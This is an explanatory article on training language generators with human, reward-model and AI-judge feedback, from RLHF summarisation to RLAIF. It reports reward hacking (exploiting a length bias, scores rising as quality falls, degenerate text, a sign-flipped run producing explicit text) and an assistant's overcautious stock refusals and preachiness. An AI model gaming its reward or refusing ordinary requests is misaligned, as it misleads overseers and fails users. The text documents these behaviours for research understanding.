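# Training language generators with stronger or weaker evaluator models in place of human labels

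## Training a text generator on an evaluator's judgement

Language models learn to write by imitating text that people have written. Since the late 2010s, researchers have often added a further stage, in which an evaluator scores the model's texts and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The model being trained is called the generator. The evaluator can be a person, a model trained on people's choices, another language model, or a reader model that has to answer questions from the text. This method suits tasks such as summarising, whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, but the generator also learns the evaluator's mistakes.

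*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) prints two summaries of a Reddit post, written by models of equal size. The second model had been trained on human preferences. In the post, a man of 20 asks a dating-advice forum for tips on what to bring and do on his first ever date, which is the next day, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous. The first summary mentions the beach and the recent meeting and repeats his questions. The second mentions that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow, that they will cycle and that he is nervous and excited, and then asks for the same tips.

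The second summary gives more information but is longer, so it isn't obvious which is better. The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Even with that rule, they agreed with one another on just 73% of comparisons, and the labellers they hired agreed with them on 77%. What the generator learns depends on who makes these comparisons.

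### What imitation aims at

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given an input such as the forum post, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the phrase has probability 0.009. These products become tiny for longer texts, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

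Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of text by raising the probability of each token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, here posts paired with the summaries their authors wrote. This can greatly change how a model responds. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking a model what the capital of France is. A model that has only been pretrained may continue with more questions about capitals, whereas one fine-tuned on questions and answers will reply that it is Paris.

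Fine-tuning on examples rewards a model for resembling them, which is only a rough measure of quality. Suppose the next word in the human summary is "nervous" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss at that token is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, whether the model spread the other 90% over "anxious" and "worried" or over "married". As Stiennon and colleagues observe, the training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless synonym. It also pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. The human summary of the beach post, for example, calls the outing a first date after three years in a relationship, which would lead most readers to miss that the man has never been on a date. Another problem is that the model always continues human-written text during training but continues its own text in use, so an early mistake can lead it into passages unlike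 any it was trained on.

### Rewarding whole texts

Reinforcement learning trains the generator on scores instead of examples. The generator receives a post and writes a summary, the evaluator scores the finished summary, and an update to the generator's parameters makes high-scoring summaries more probable. This repeats with new posts. The oldest version of the update, called REINFORCE, computes the parameter change that would raise the probability of the sampled summary and multiplies that change by the score. Implementations commonly subtract an average score first. If two sampled summaries score 1.2 and 0.4, subtracting their mean of 0.8 leaves +0.4 and −0.4, so the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

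In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback in text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues point out that this works whether or not the feedback is differentiable. Training doesn't require knowing how a small change in the text would change the score, so the evaluator can be a person or a program whose workings are hidden. But the feedback is coarse, because one score covers about 40 tokens without showing which of them raised or lowered it. Training therefore needs many samples to separate the useful choices from the accidental ones.

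A generator that chases the score alone will tend to find texts that score well without being good (reward hacking). Developers therefore usually deduct a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The objective becomes:

expected reward − β × KL(trained generator ‖ starting generator)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each text the trained generator writes, the calculation divides the trained generator's probability for that text by the starting version's and takes the logarithm. KL is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of divergence.

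Suppose a summary scores 1.2 and its log-probability ratio is 10, which means that training has made it about 22,000 times as probable. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 0.7. A second summary with a score of 1.0 and a ratio of 2 has a higher net reward, 0.9. With β at 0.01, the first summary has the higher net reward, 1.10 against 0.98. If the first summary is 40 tokens long, the factor of 22,000 amounts to making each token about 1.28 times as probable, on average. Programs often subtract the penalty token by token and add the evaluator's score once, at the end of the text, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

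Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the generator from settling on a single way of writing and to keep its summaries similar to those their evaluator had learned to judge. The penalty also limits language drift, the loss of ordinary grammar or word meaning under training for reward. But it applies equally to a real improvement in style and to a change of the same size that only tricks the evaluator.

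Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use an evaluator and requires no training. It draws n texts from an unchanged generator, scores them and keeps the top one. If one draft in five is good and the evaluator never errs, the chance of ending with a good draft is 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16. This method requires extra computation each time it is used, whereas reinforcement learning requires it once, in advance. Developers can also fine-tune the generator on the winning drafts, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. But evaluators do err, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's book, warns that a larger n also makes it easier to find texts that exploit a flaw in the scoring.

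### Where the reward comes from

Fernandes and colleagues treat human feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more texts and returns a score, a ranking or a comment. They note that this is a simplification, because different people may judge the same text differently. The same description fits automated evaluators.

| Source of reward | What goes in | What comes out | What still needs people |
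|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The input and one or more texts, often two | A choice, ranking or rating | Every single label, and the instructions for labelling |
| Reward model | The input and one text | One number | The comparisons from which it learns, and new ones as the generator's writing changes |
| Judge | The input, one or more texts, and written instructions | A preference or score, often with reasons | The criteria, and spot checks of the verdicts |
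| Listener | The text without the input, and a task such as a question | An answer, whose correctness sets the reward | The choice of task, and a way to know the right answer |

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every text it samples, far more than human labellers could supply, so developers train a reward model on a finite set of human comparisons and let it score the rest. A judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict, and it needs no training on comparisons. Its instructions may include a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt the generator answered. For the beach post, a rubric might require a summary to mention that this is a first date. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model labellers is that human preference data are noisy but carry little systematic bias, while data from models are consistent but carry more of it. Noise tends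 to average out over many comparisons, but the generator can learn a bias that runs through all of them.

A listener is a model that reads only the summary and answers questions about the post. It can work out how the couple will get to the beach only from the second summary, and when they met only from the first. The reward is objective once somebody has fixed the questions, but choosing them depends on human judgement about what matters in the post.

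### Three meanings of evaluator skill

When researchers call one evaluator stronger than another, they may mean that it has more parameters, that it is better at the task itself (it would write a better summary or solve more of the problems), or that it judges others' work more accurately. A capability gap between evaluator and generator is a difference in one of these measures, and two models that differ greatly in size may judge equally well.

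Judges of the same size differ a good deal in accuracy. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight judges built on 7-billion-parameter models, using four benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two responses. Their average accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 72.7%, with the researchers' own method scoring highest. The differences came from the judges' training. A bigger judge doesn't always help, either. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o, a much stronger commercial model, on marking solutions to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems as correct or incorrect. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, filtering solutions with GPT-4o helped no more than filtering them with a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither helped much.

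Models that are better at answering questions also tend to be better at judging answers, but a model that can solve a particular question often still misjudges responses to it. Sun and colleagues found that giving their judges the right answers raised all of them to about 95% accuracy, which suggests that not knowing the answer had held them back. Yet the same team found that models misjudged between 14% and 37% of the queries they could solve on their own. Random guessing between two responses would be wrong half the time, so the upper figure is closer to chance than to perfect judgement. An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024), reports a milder version of this result, in which evaluators correctly judged 80–90% of answers to questions they had solved themselves, where one would expect all of them.

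Being able to solve a problem still helps a model assess solutions to it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that a model identified the earliest wrong step in a worked solution 34 to 46 percentage points more often on problems it had solved than on problems it had not. Part of that difference may reflect problem difficulty, since easy problems are easier both to solve and to mark.

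An evaluator's accuracy also depends on which generator wrote the text. Zhou and colleagues found that errors are harder to detect in text from strong generators than in text from weak ones, so accuracy measured on one generator's texts may overstate the evaluator's accuracy once that generator has improved.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

A generator can learn little from an evaluator that recognises good work only where the generator already produces it reliably. Best-of-n and related methods assume that recognising good work is easier than producing it, which *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls their "working premise". Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give three reasons for it. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, because a yes-or-no verdict is one small decision while an answer is a sequence of them. Some computational problems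 have solutions that are far quicker to check than to find. In matters of taste, people can see that a page of Shakespeare is excellent without being able to write one.

Davidson and colleagues tested the first of these by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answer unaided, and they retained the ability to judge better than the ability to answer when training moved on to unrelated material. But this advantage usually disappeared once a model had seen a fact often enough. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, which is a weakness in an evaluator. There is less evidence for matters of taste. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) hypothesizes that the advantage extends to creative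 writing, and reports that two small models could pick a piece from their own drafts that was better than what they wrote in a single attempt. The margin grew with the number of drafts.

Other work suggests that judging an answer may not be easier than generating one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models, unlike people, learn to generate outputs more readily than to understand them. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge with no reference answer must in effect solve the problem again and compare answers. In the simplest version of this hypothesis, a judge that solves 60% of problems would reject 40% of correct answers. The hypothesis covers only questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence.

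How much checking helps seems to depend largely on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking brought larger gains on Sudoku, where a filled grid can be checked against the rules, than on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver. Summarising involves both kinds of checking. A person comparing the two beach summaries can check "tomorrow" and "cycling" against the post without having written either sentence. Deciding whether the man's nerves belong in the summary is harder and requires the same sense of what matters that a good writer needs.

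## Learning to summarise from human feedback

Before researchers used models of human judgement to reward summaries, they commonly rewarded them for sharing words with a human-written summary. The usual measure is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), from Chin-Yew Lin's paper *ROUGE* (2004). It counts what a machine's summary has in common with one or more human-written ones, called references. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words in the same order in both texts.

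Suppose the reference summary is "he is nervous about his first date tomorrow". The false summary "he is nervous about his last date tomorrow" contains seven of the reference's eight words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.88. "Tomorrow brings a first date and he feels anxious" is accurate but contains only four of those words, so it scores 0.50. On ROUGE-2, the false summary scores 0.71 and the accurate one 0.14. Training for ROUGE would therefore push a generator towards the false summary.

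ROUGE stayed in use because a better summariser will usually have a higher mean score over hundreds of documents. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the score of each individual summary, and Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* how unreliable those scores are. They took 500 news articles with five summaries each, four by machines and one reference, which crowd workers had rated for an earlier study. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-2 picked out as good, 41% met that standard. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as worse ones. This is a serious fault in a reward, because the generator needs to learn what separates the best summaries from mediocre ones.

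### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a model that predicts the human ratings. It reads the article and the summary and outputs a score, so it needs no reference summary. They trained it on the same 2,500 summaries, each rated by five workers. This was too little data to retrain a large language model, so they kept the parameters of BERT, a pretrained model, fixed and trained only a small network on top of it.

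They trained one version to predict the rating itself and another to predict which of two summaries of the same article had the higher rating. The comparison version did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.49 for the rating version and 0.26 for ROUGE-2. Only 56% of the summaries it picked out as good were good.

The learned reward still trained a better summariser than ROUGE did. The researchers took an existing summariser that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them, and trained the selecting part twice, once with each reward. Three readers then rated the results for 20 articles. The summariser trained on the learned reward got the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the one trained on ROUGE for 15%, although the learned reward had lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 40.9 to 39.2. The difference was large, although the test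 was small.

Changing the reward could not have corrected some errors. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, turned up late to a workout, but the summary said Mayweather had made the promise. This error came from the part of the program that rephrased sentences, which had learned by imitation alone.

### When labellers and researchers want different things

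In the same year, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a learned reward to train a whole language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers saw four texts at a time and chose the best. An earlier version of the task had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but even good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the generator's writing changed.

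The method worked well for style. After training on 5,000 choices, the generator wrote story continuations that people found more cheerful than the original model's 88% of the time, or more vividly descriptive 86% of the time. For summaries, the team collected up to 60,000 labels on each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles, and the results looked even better. Labellers preferred the generator's summaries to the human-written references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

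But the generator had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A program that outputs the first three sentences of the text beat the trained generator 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

An advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 and 29 of the trained generator's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only imitated the reference summaries. The labelling instructions penalised invented information and did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues did not think this fully explained the labellers' preference for copying, because labellers also preferred a post's first three sentences to a human summary for 97% of the Reddit posts. They concluded that many labellers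 had mainly been checking whether summaries were copied, which is quick to do.

The agreement figures support that reading. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time. A researcher and a hired labeller agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. Random choice would give 25%. The reward model may well have learned its labellers' taste correctly. Asking the same labellers to assess the finished generator could never expose the problem, and the paper calls such evaluation "perilous".

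The team also blamed its own procedure. Labels arrived continuously while the generator trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, so by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already influenced the reward. A bug showed more plainly how closely training follows the reward. It reversed the sign of the reward and the KL penalty, so the generator kept writing fluent English while learning to produce whatever labellers would rate worst. Labellers had instructions to reject sexually explicit text, and the generator soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until the run had finished.

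### Reddit posts and 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, kept most of this method and spent much of their effort on the labels. They chose summarising Reddit posts as their main task because copying the opening sentences already works so well on news. From about three million posts, they selected 123,169 that covered topics a general reader would understand and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens written by the posters. They used this narrow range of lengths to stop labellers from judging summaries by length alone. Fine-tuning on these posts and summaries produced the starting generator.

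The labellers were about 80 contractors. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post that accompanied the paper, the team trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls and monitored how often their choices matched the researchers'. It paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had less reason to hurry.

In each task, a labeller read one post and two summaries and chose the better summary. The summaries came from several sources, including the starting generator, later versions of it and the human references. The team gathered labels in batches and trained between them, so it could check the quality of each batch before using it. It collected 64,832 comparisons in total. The 77% agreement between labellers and researchers was measured on one subset of these, and over the whole training corpus it was 73%.

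Some pairs of summaries are much harder to judge than others. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), a study of the same data, notes that the original researchers agreed on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from a single feedback-trained generator, and on about 80% when one came from a supervised model and the other from a person. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from details that one reader had missed, although people also tend to give way to one another in discussion.

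### Turning choices into scores

The reward model converts the labellers' choices into scores. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned summariser, with a new final layer that outputs one number, r, in place of the probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r of the chosen summary − r of the rejected summary)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring summary 69% of the time. If the labeller does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chooses the other, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The gradient on each score is also more than twice as large in the second case, because its size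 equals the probability the model gave to the summary the labeller rejected.

The reward model learns how much better one summary is than another only from how consistently people choose it. If labellers split evenly between two kinds of summary, the loss is lowest when both kinds get the same score. If 69% of labellers favour one kind, the loss is lowest when that kind scores 0.8 higher. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the reference summaries averaged zero. On that scale, labellers should prefer a summary scoring 1.2 to an average-scoring reference about 77% of the time.

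What the reward model learns depends on which pairs people compare as well as on what they choose. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the OpenAI data: one with the highest agreement among labellers, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each. The model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on new comparisons. The one trained on the low-agreement set was by far the least accurate, as one would expect when the labels are close to random.

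The researchers compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. After training on the high-agreement set, where labellers' choices were near-unanimous, the scores tracked factual consistency well (a rank correlation of 0.75) and the selection of important content less well (0.51). After training on the spread, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.74. A plausible explanation is that labellers readily agree that a statement is false but are more divided over what deserves mention. A developer who discards disputed comparisons as noise may therefore also discard much of what the labellers know about relevance.

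### Optimising against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained the generator to raise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The prompts came from a larger set of 287,790 posts. This stage can use any suitable post because the reward does not depend on a reference summary.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is similar to REINFORCE but makes more cautious updates. It uses an additional network, the value function, to predict from an unfinished summary how much reward the finished one will receive. PPO makes a token more probable if the summary turned out better than predicted, and less probable if it turned out worse. It also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective for one batch of summaries. With the common limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.10 improves the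 objective only until the probability reaches 0.12.

That limit applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restrains the total change. In an earlier test by Ziegler and colleagues that rewarded positive sentiment, a generator trained without the penalty produced continuations that degenerated into strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

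A full run took a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and its reward, and people scored none of the summaries. Human judgement came from the 64,832 comparisons, about one for every 15 summaries the reward model scored in a single run. If the generator began writing a kind of summary that the labellers had never compared, the reward model would still score it, and nobody could correct that score until the next batch of labels. The reward model was the same size as the generator it trained, as was the value function.

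### How good the summaries were

When a generator with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on human feedback, labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. A generator trained only to imitate the references reached 43%, even though it was about ten times as large. A feedback-trained generator with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70%.

Length accounts for part of the models' success. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the generators moved towards the maximum length allowed. The researchers estimated that at equal length the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have been preferred about 65% of the time, which would mean length explains about 5 of the 20 percentage points by which it exceeded an even split. Whether those points should count as an error is debatable, because the labellers had been asked to judge how well a summary conveyed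 the post, and a longer summary can convey more.

The reference summaries were also fairly easy to beat, because forum users wrote them for their own posts, not always with care. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter generator full marks 45% of the time, the references 23% and a supervised model of the same size 20%. OpenAI concluded that its models had probably not reached human level. The experiment shows that training on feedback beat imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but OpenAI did not test whether it would also beat spending the same money on excellent human summaries for a model to imitate.

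The improvement carried over to news articles, which are more than twice as long as the posts and written in a different style. Without further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter generator wrote summaries that labellers rated above the news references after controlling for length. It did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. Pretraining had included news, but all the human comparisons and reinforcement learning had used Reddit posts, so the generators had learned something about summarising from the reward that applied beyond Reddit.

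ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to choose between two summaries from their supervised models, it matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time. For summaries from the feedback-trained generator, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

### What the reward model had learned

The researchers then tested the reward model itself as an evaluator. Although it had never trained on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with labellers on pairs of them nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another. In another test, labellers made small edits that improved a summary, and the researchers checked how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version.

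| Test | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a labeller's choice between news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Favours a summary after a small improving edit | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Favours the original over a version with the people's roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% | not reported |
| Favours an improving edit that shortens the summary | not reported | 62.6% | 76.4% |

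Reversing roles, as in changing "my sister owes me money" to "I owe my sister money", hardly changes the word counts. The Mayweather summary contained this kind of error. The larger reward model chose the original over the reversed version 97% of the time, so it must have learned to use meaning as well as vocabulary.

The reward model's clearest weakness was its bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people favoured the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 66% for the reward model and almost the same figure for people.) The labellers' own liking for longer summaries cannot explain this gap, because people were judging the same edits. The reward model had exaggerated the tendency in its training data. A cap of 48 tokens limited how far the generator could exploit this bias but did not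 address the reward model's other mistakes. When the team weakened the KL penalty enough, labellers liked the summaries less even as the predicted reward rose.

The team trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to find out what makes them more accurate. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. If those rates held, a gain of five points would take roughly 23 times as many comparisons or a model about seven times as large. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller. That leaves limited room to improve, because people disagree on about a quarter of the pairs.

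Collecting more comparisons was expensive. The dataset had already taken thousands of hours of labelling, plus the time researchers spent supervising it. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter generator took about 320 GPU-days. Since 2020, developers have extended the method from summaries to the general behaviour of chat assistants, and language models have taken over much of the labelling. Models with 6.7 billion parameters are now considered small.

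Using a larger reward model improved accuracy with less human labour than collecting more labels. Accuracy rose 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and at that rate a 13-billion-parameter reward model would be about six points more accurate at judging summaries than a 1.3-billion-parameter one. But Stiennon and colleagues matched the size of each reward model to its generator, so their main results cannot show whether a small generator would have learned to write better summaries from the larger reward model.

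## A language model as the labeller

Choosing the better of two summaries is a language task, so a general language model can do it. The model reads the instructions, the post and both summaries, then answers "the first" or "the second". It can do this faster and more cheaply than a person.

### Principles in place of labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic trained a chat assistant using human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harmlessness. An earlier assistant, trained on human labels for both, often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal. Crowd workers had rewarded these refusals, which are harmless. Correcting this with human labels would have required collecting new comparisons under new instructions. The team instead wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them. One principle favours the response that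 a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

In the first stage, which used no comparisons, the team gave an assistant trained only for helpfulness prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant recommended an app. The team then prompted the same model to list what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite it. The new answer advised against the idea as an invasion of privacy. The team ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each request, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones to produce the starting generator.

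The model then wrote pairs of responses to 182,831 provocative prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. For each pair, a judge received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The team recorded the judge's probabilities of answering "A" and "B" and scaled them to add up to one. They trained a single reward model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning against it as they would with human labels. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

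Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. The probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so when the judge gave a response a 70% chance of being better, it was right about 70% of the time. Rounding discards that information. Having the judge reason in writing before its verdict made it more accurate but left its probabilities poorly calibrated, because the reasoning usually named a winner and the probability of that answer was then close to 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.98 became 0.6, which reduced the gap in scores that best fits the label from 3.9 to 0.4. Without the limit, the generator learned to write more extreme responses.

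Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it rarely evaded questions. The comparison isn't quite fair to the human labels, because the final raters were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, whereas the workers who supplied the training labels had simply picked the less harmful answer. The result therefore shows that being able to restate the goal and relabel everything is useful, but it is weaker evidence that a model recognises harm better than people do.

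Training for too long made the assistant preachy and led it to add stock reassurance to its answers, telling people who had asked offensive questions that they were valued. The team responded partly by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### From a prompt to a preference

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested model labels against human labels for the same task under the same instructions, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The tests covered summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summaries, Lee and colleagues reused the Reddit posts and human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 work. Their models were the large, small and extra-small versions of Google's PaLM 2. The generator was always extra-small, and the labeller in the main experiments was large.

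The labelling prompt for summaries opens by defining a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then gives the post and the two candidate summaries, followed by a request to explain which is better. After the model writes its explanation, the program appends it to the prompt, adds "Preferred Summary=" and reads the probabilities that the next token is "1" or "2". If these are 0.56 and 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.7 and 0.3.

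The order of the candidates affects the verdict, an error known as position bias. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the order, and averaged the results. For example, if the beach post summary that mentions cycling gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the other summary gets 0.6 when first and 0.3 when second, so each scores higher when it comes first. The cycling summary's average is 0.55, which means the labeller still slightly prefers it after the effect of order has cancelled out.

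The reward model trains on this 0.55 directly. If d is the cycling summary's score minus its rival's, the loss for the pair is:

loss = −0.55 ln σ(d) − 0.45 ln(1 − σ(d))

This loss is lowest where σ(d) equals 0.55, at a score difference of about 0.2. A label of 1 would instead keep pushing the two scores apart, however unsure the labeller was.

Position bias was worst in the smallest model. The large labeller preferred the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the small one for 21% and the extra-small one for 56%. In those cases, the large model nearly always favoured the first summary, and the other two the second. Averaging over both orders removes the bias but doesn't improve the labeller's judgement. If a labeller always answers "2" with the same confidence, every pair averages to 0.5, which gives the reward model no information about which summary is better.

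Agreement with human choices also depended on the prompt. Simply asking which summary was better gave 76.1% agreement, and adding the definitions and the request for an explanation raised this to 78.0%. Worked examples, which often help language models, made the summary labels worse. With the definitions but no explanation, eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The explanations were also sometimes wrong. The labeller rejected one summary for a claim that somebody's girlfriend had graduated from college, but the summary contained no such claim.

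Lee and colleagues compared the model's 78.0% agreement with human labels to the 73–77% agreement among people in the 2020 work, and concluded that the model did well. The comparison favours the model because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, which are easier. They also used these human labels to select the best prompt for each task, so the method still needed a few thousand of them.

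A modest model can also produce better labels if it attempts the task first. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter chat model answer the user's request, criticise two candidate answers using its own as a reference, and then choose between them. The model was given only one general principle, such as "best for humanity". The paper reports high-quality labels and better-performing generators. The method is consistent with the earlier finding that judges do better on questions they can answer, though a wrong reference answer could mislead the judge.

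### Scoring each text during training

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the generator's writing grows less like the texts in the comparisons, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but this is slow. Lee and colleagues tested an alternative, direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. The judge rates each new summary from 1 to 10 as the generator produces it.

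The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

s = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8, the expected rating is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. A linear rescaling that maps 1 to −1 and 10 to 1 turns this into about 0.36. Weighting the ratings by probability matters because judges tend to give many texts the same whole number. A second summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 would also have 7 as its most likely rating, but its expected rating would be 6.9, so the generator can still learn from the difference.

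Rating texts one at a time also avoids position bias, since there is no second text. But *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses conflicted with a direct ranking of the same pair in 60% of comparisons, for both people and models. Switching from comparisons to ratings may therefore change the goal of training as well as its cost.

With a reward model, the labeller labels a fixed set of pairs once, so the computation needed to use a very large model may be manageable. Direct scoring runs the judge on every text the generator samples, so Lee and colleagues used the extra-small model as the judge.

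### Results by labeller

People then ranked the finished generators' summaries without a model's help. The baseline was the supervised generator that all the others had started from. It had been fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts.

| Source of reward | Labeller's agreement with people | Win rate over the baseline | Estimated win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, through a reward model | not applicable | 73% | 61% |
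| Large labeller, through a reward model | 78.0% | 71% | 59% |
| Extra-small labeller, through a reward model | 62.7% | 68% | 59% |
| Extra-small judge, direct ratings | not reported | 74% | 65% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the generator trained on the large labeller's labels to the one trained on human labels half the time. Both generators wrote longer summaries than the baseline, which accounts for a good part of their advantage over it, as the last column shows. The small labeller agreed with people 73.8% of the time, but the researchers did not train a generator on its labels.

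Agreement fell by 15 percentage points between the large and extra-small labellers, but the win rate fell by only three. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.07, meaning that equally good generators would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time), and it disappears after correction for length. Soft labels may partly explain why the win rate fell so little. When the extra-small model chose a response by its position, averaging the two orders moved the label towards 0.5, and labels near 0.5 have little influence on the reward model. The reward models also differed less than the labellers did. On held-out human comparisons, the reward model trained on extra-small labels was 66.4% accurate, and the one trained on large labels was 74.2% accurate.

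Training the generator directly on the extra-small model's ratings worked even better. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time, or an estimated 56% at equal length, over those from a generator trained with a reward model fitted to the extra-small model's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the generator learns from the judge itself, rather than from a second model that learns the judge's preferences imperfectly, and because the ratings stay current as the generator changes. The experiment changed both factors at once and also switched from comparisons to ratings, so it cannot separate their effects.

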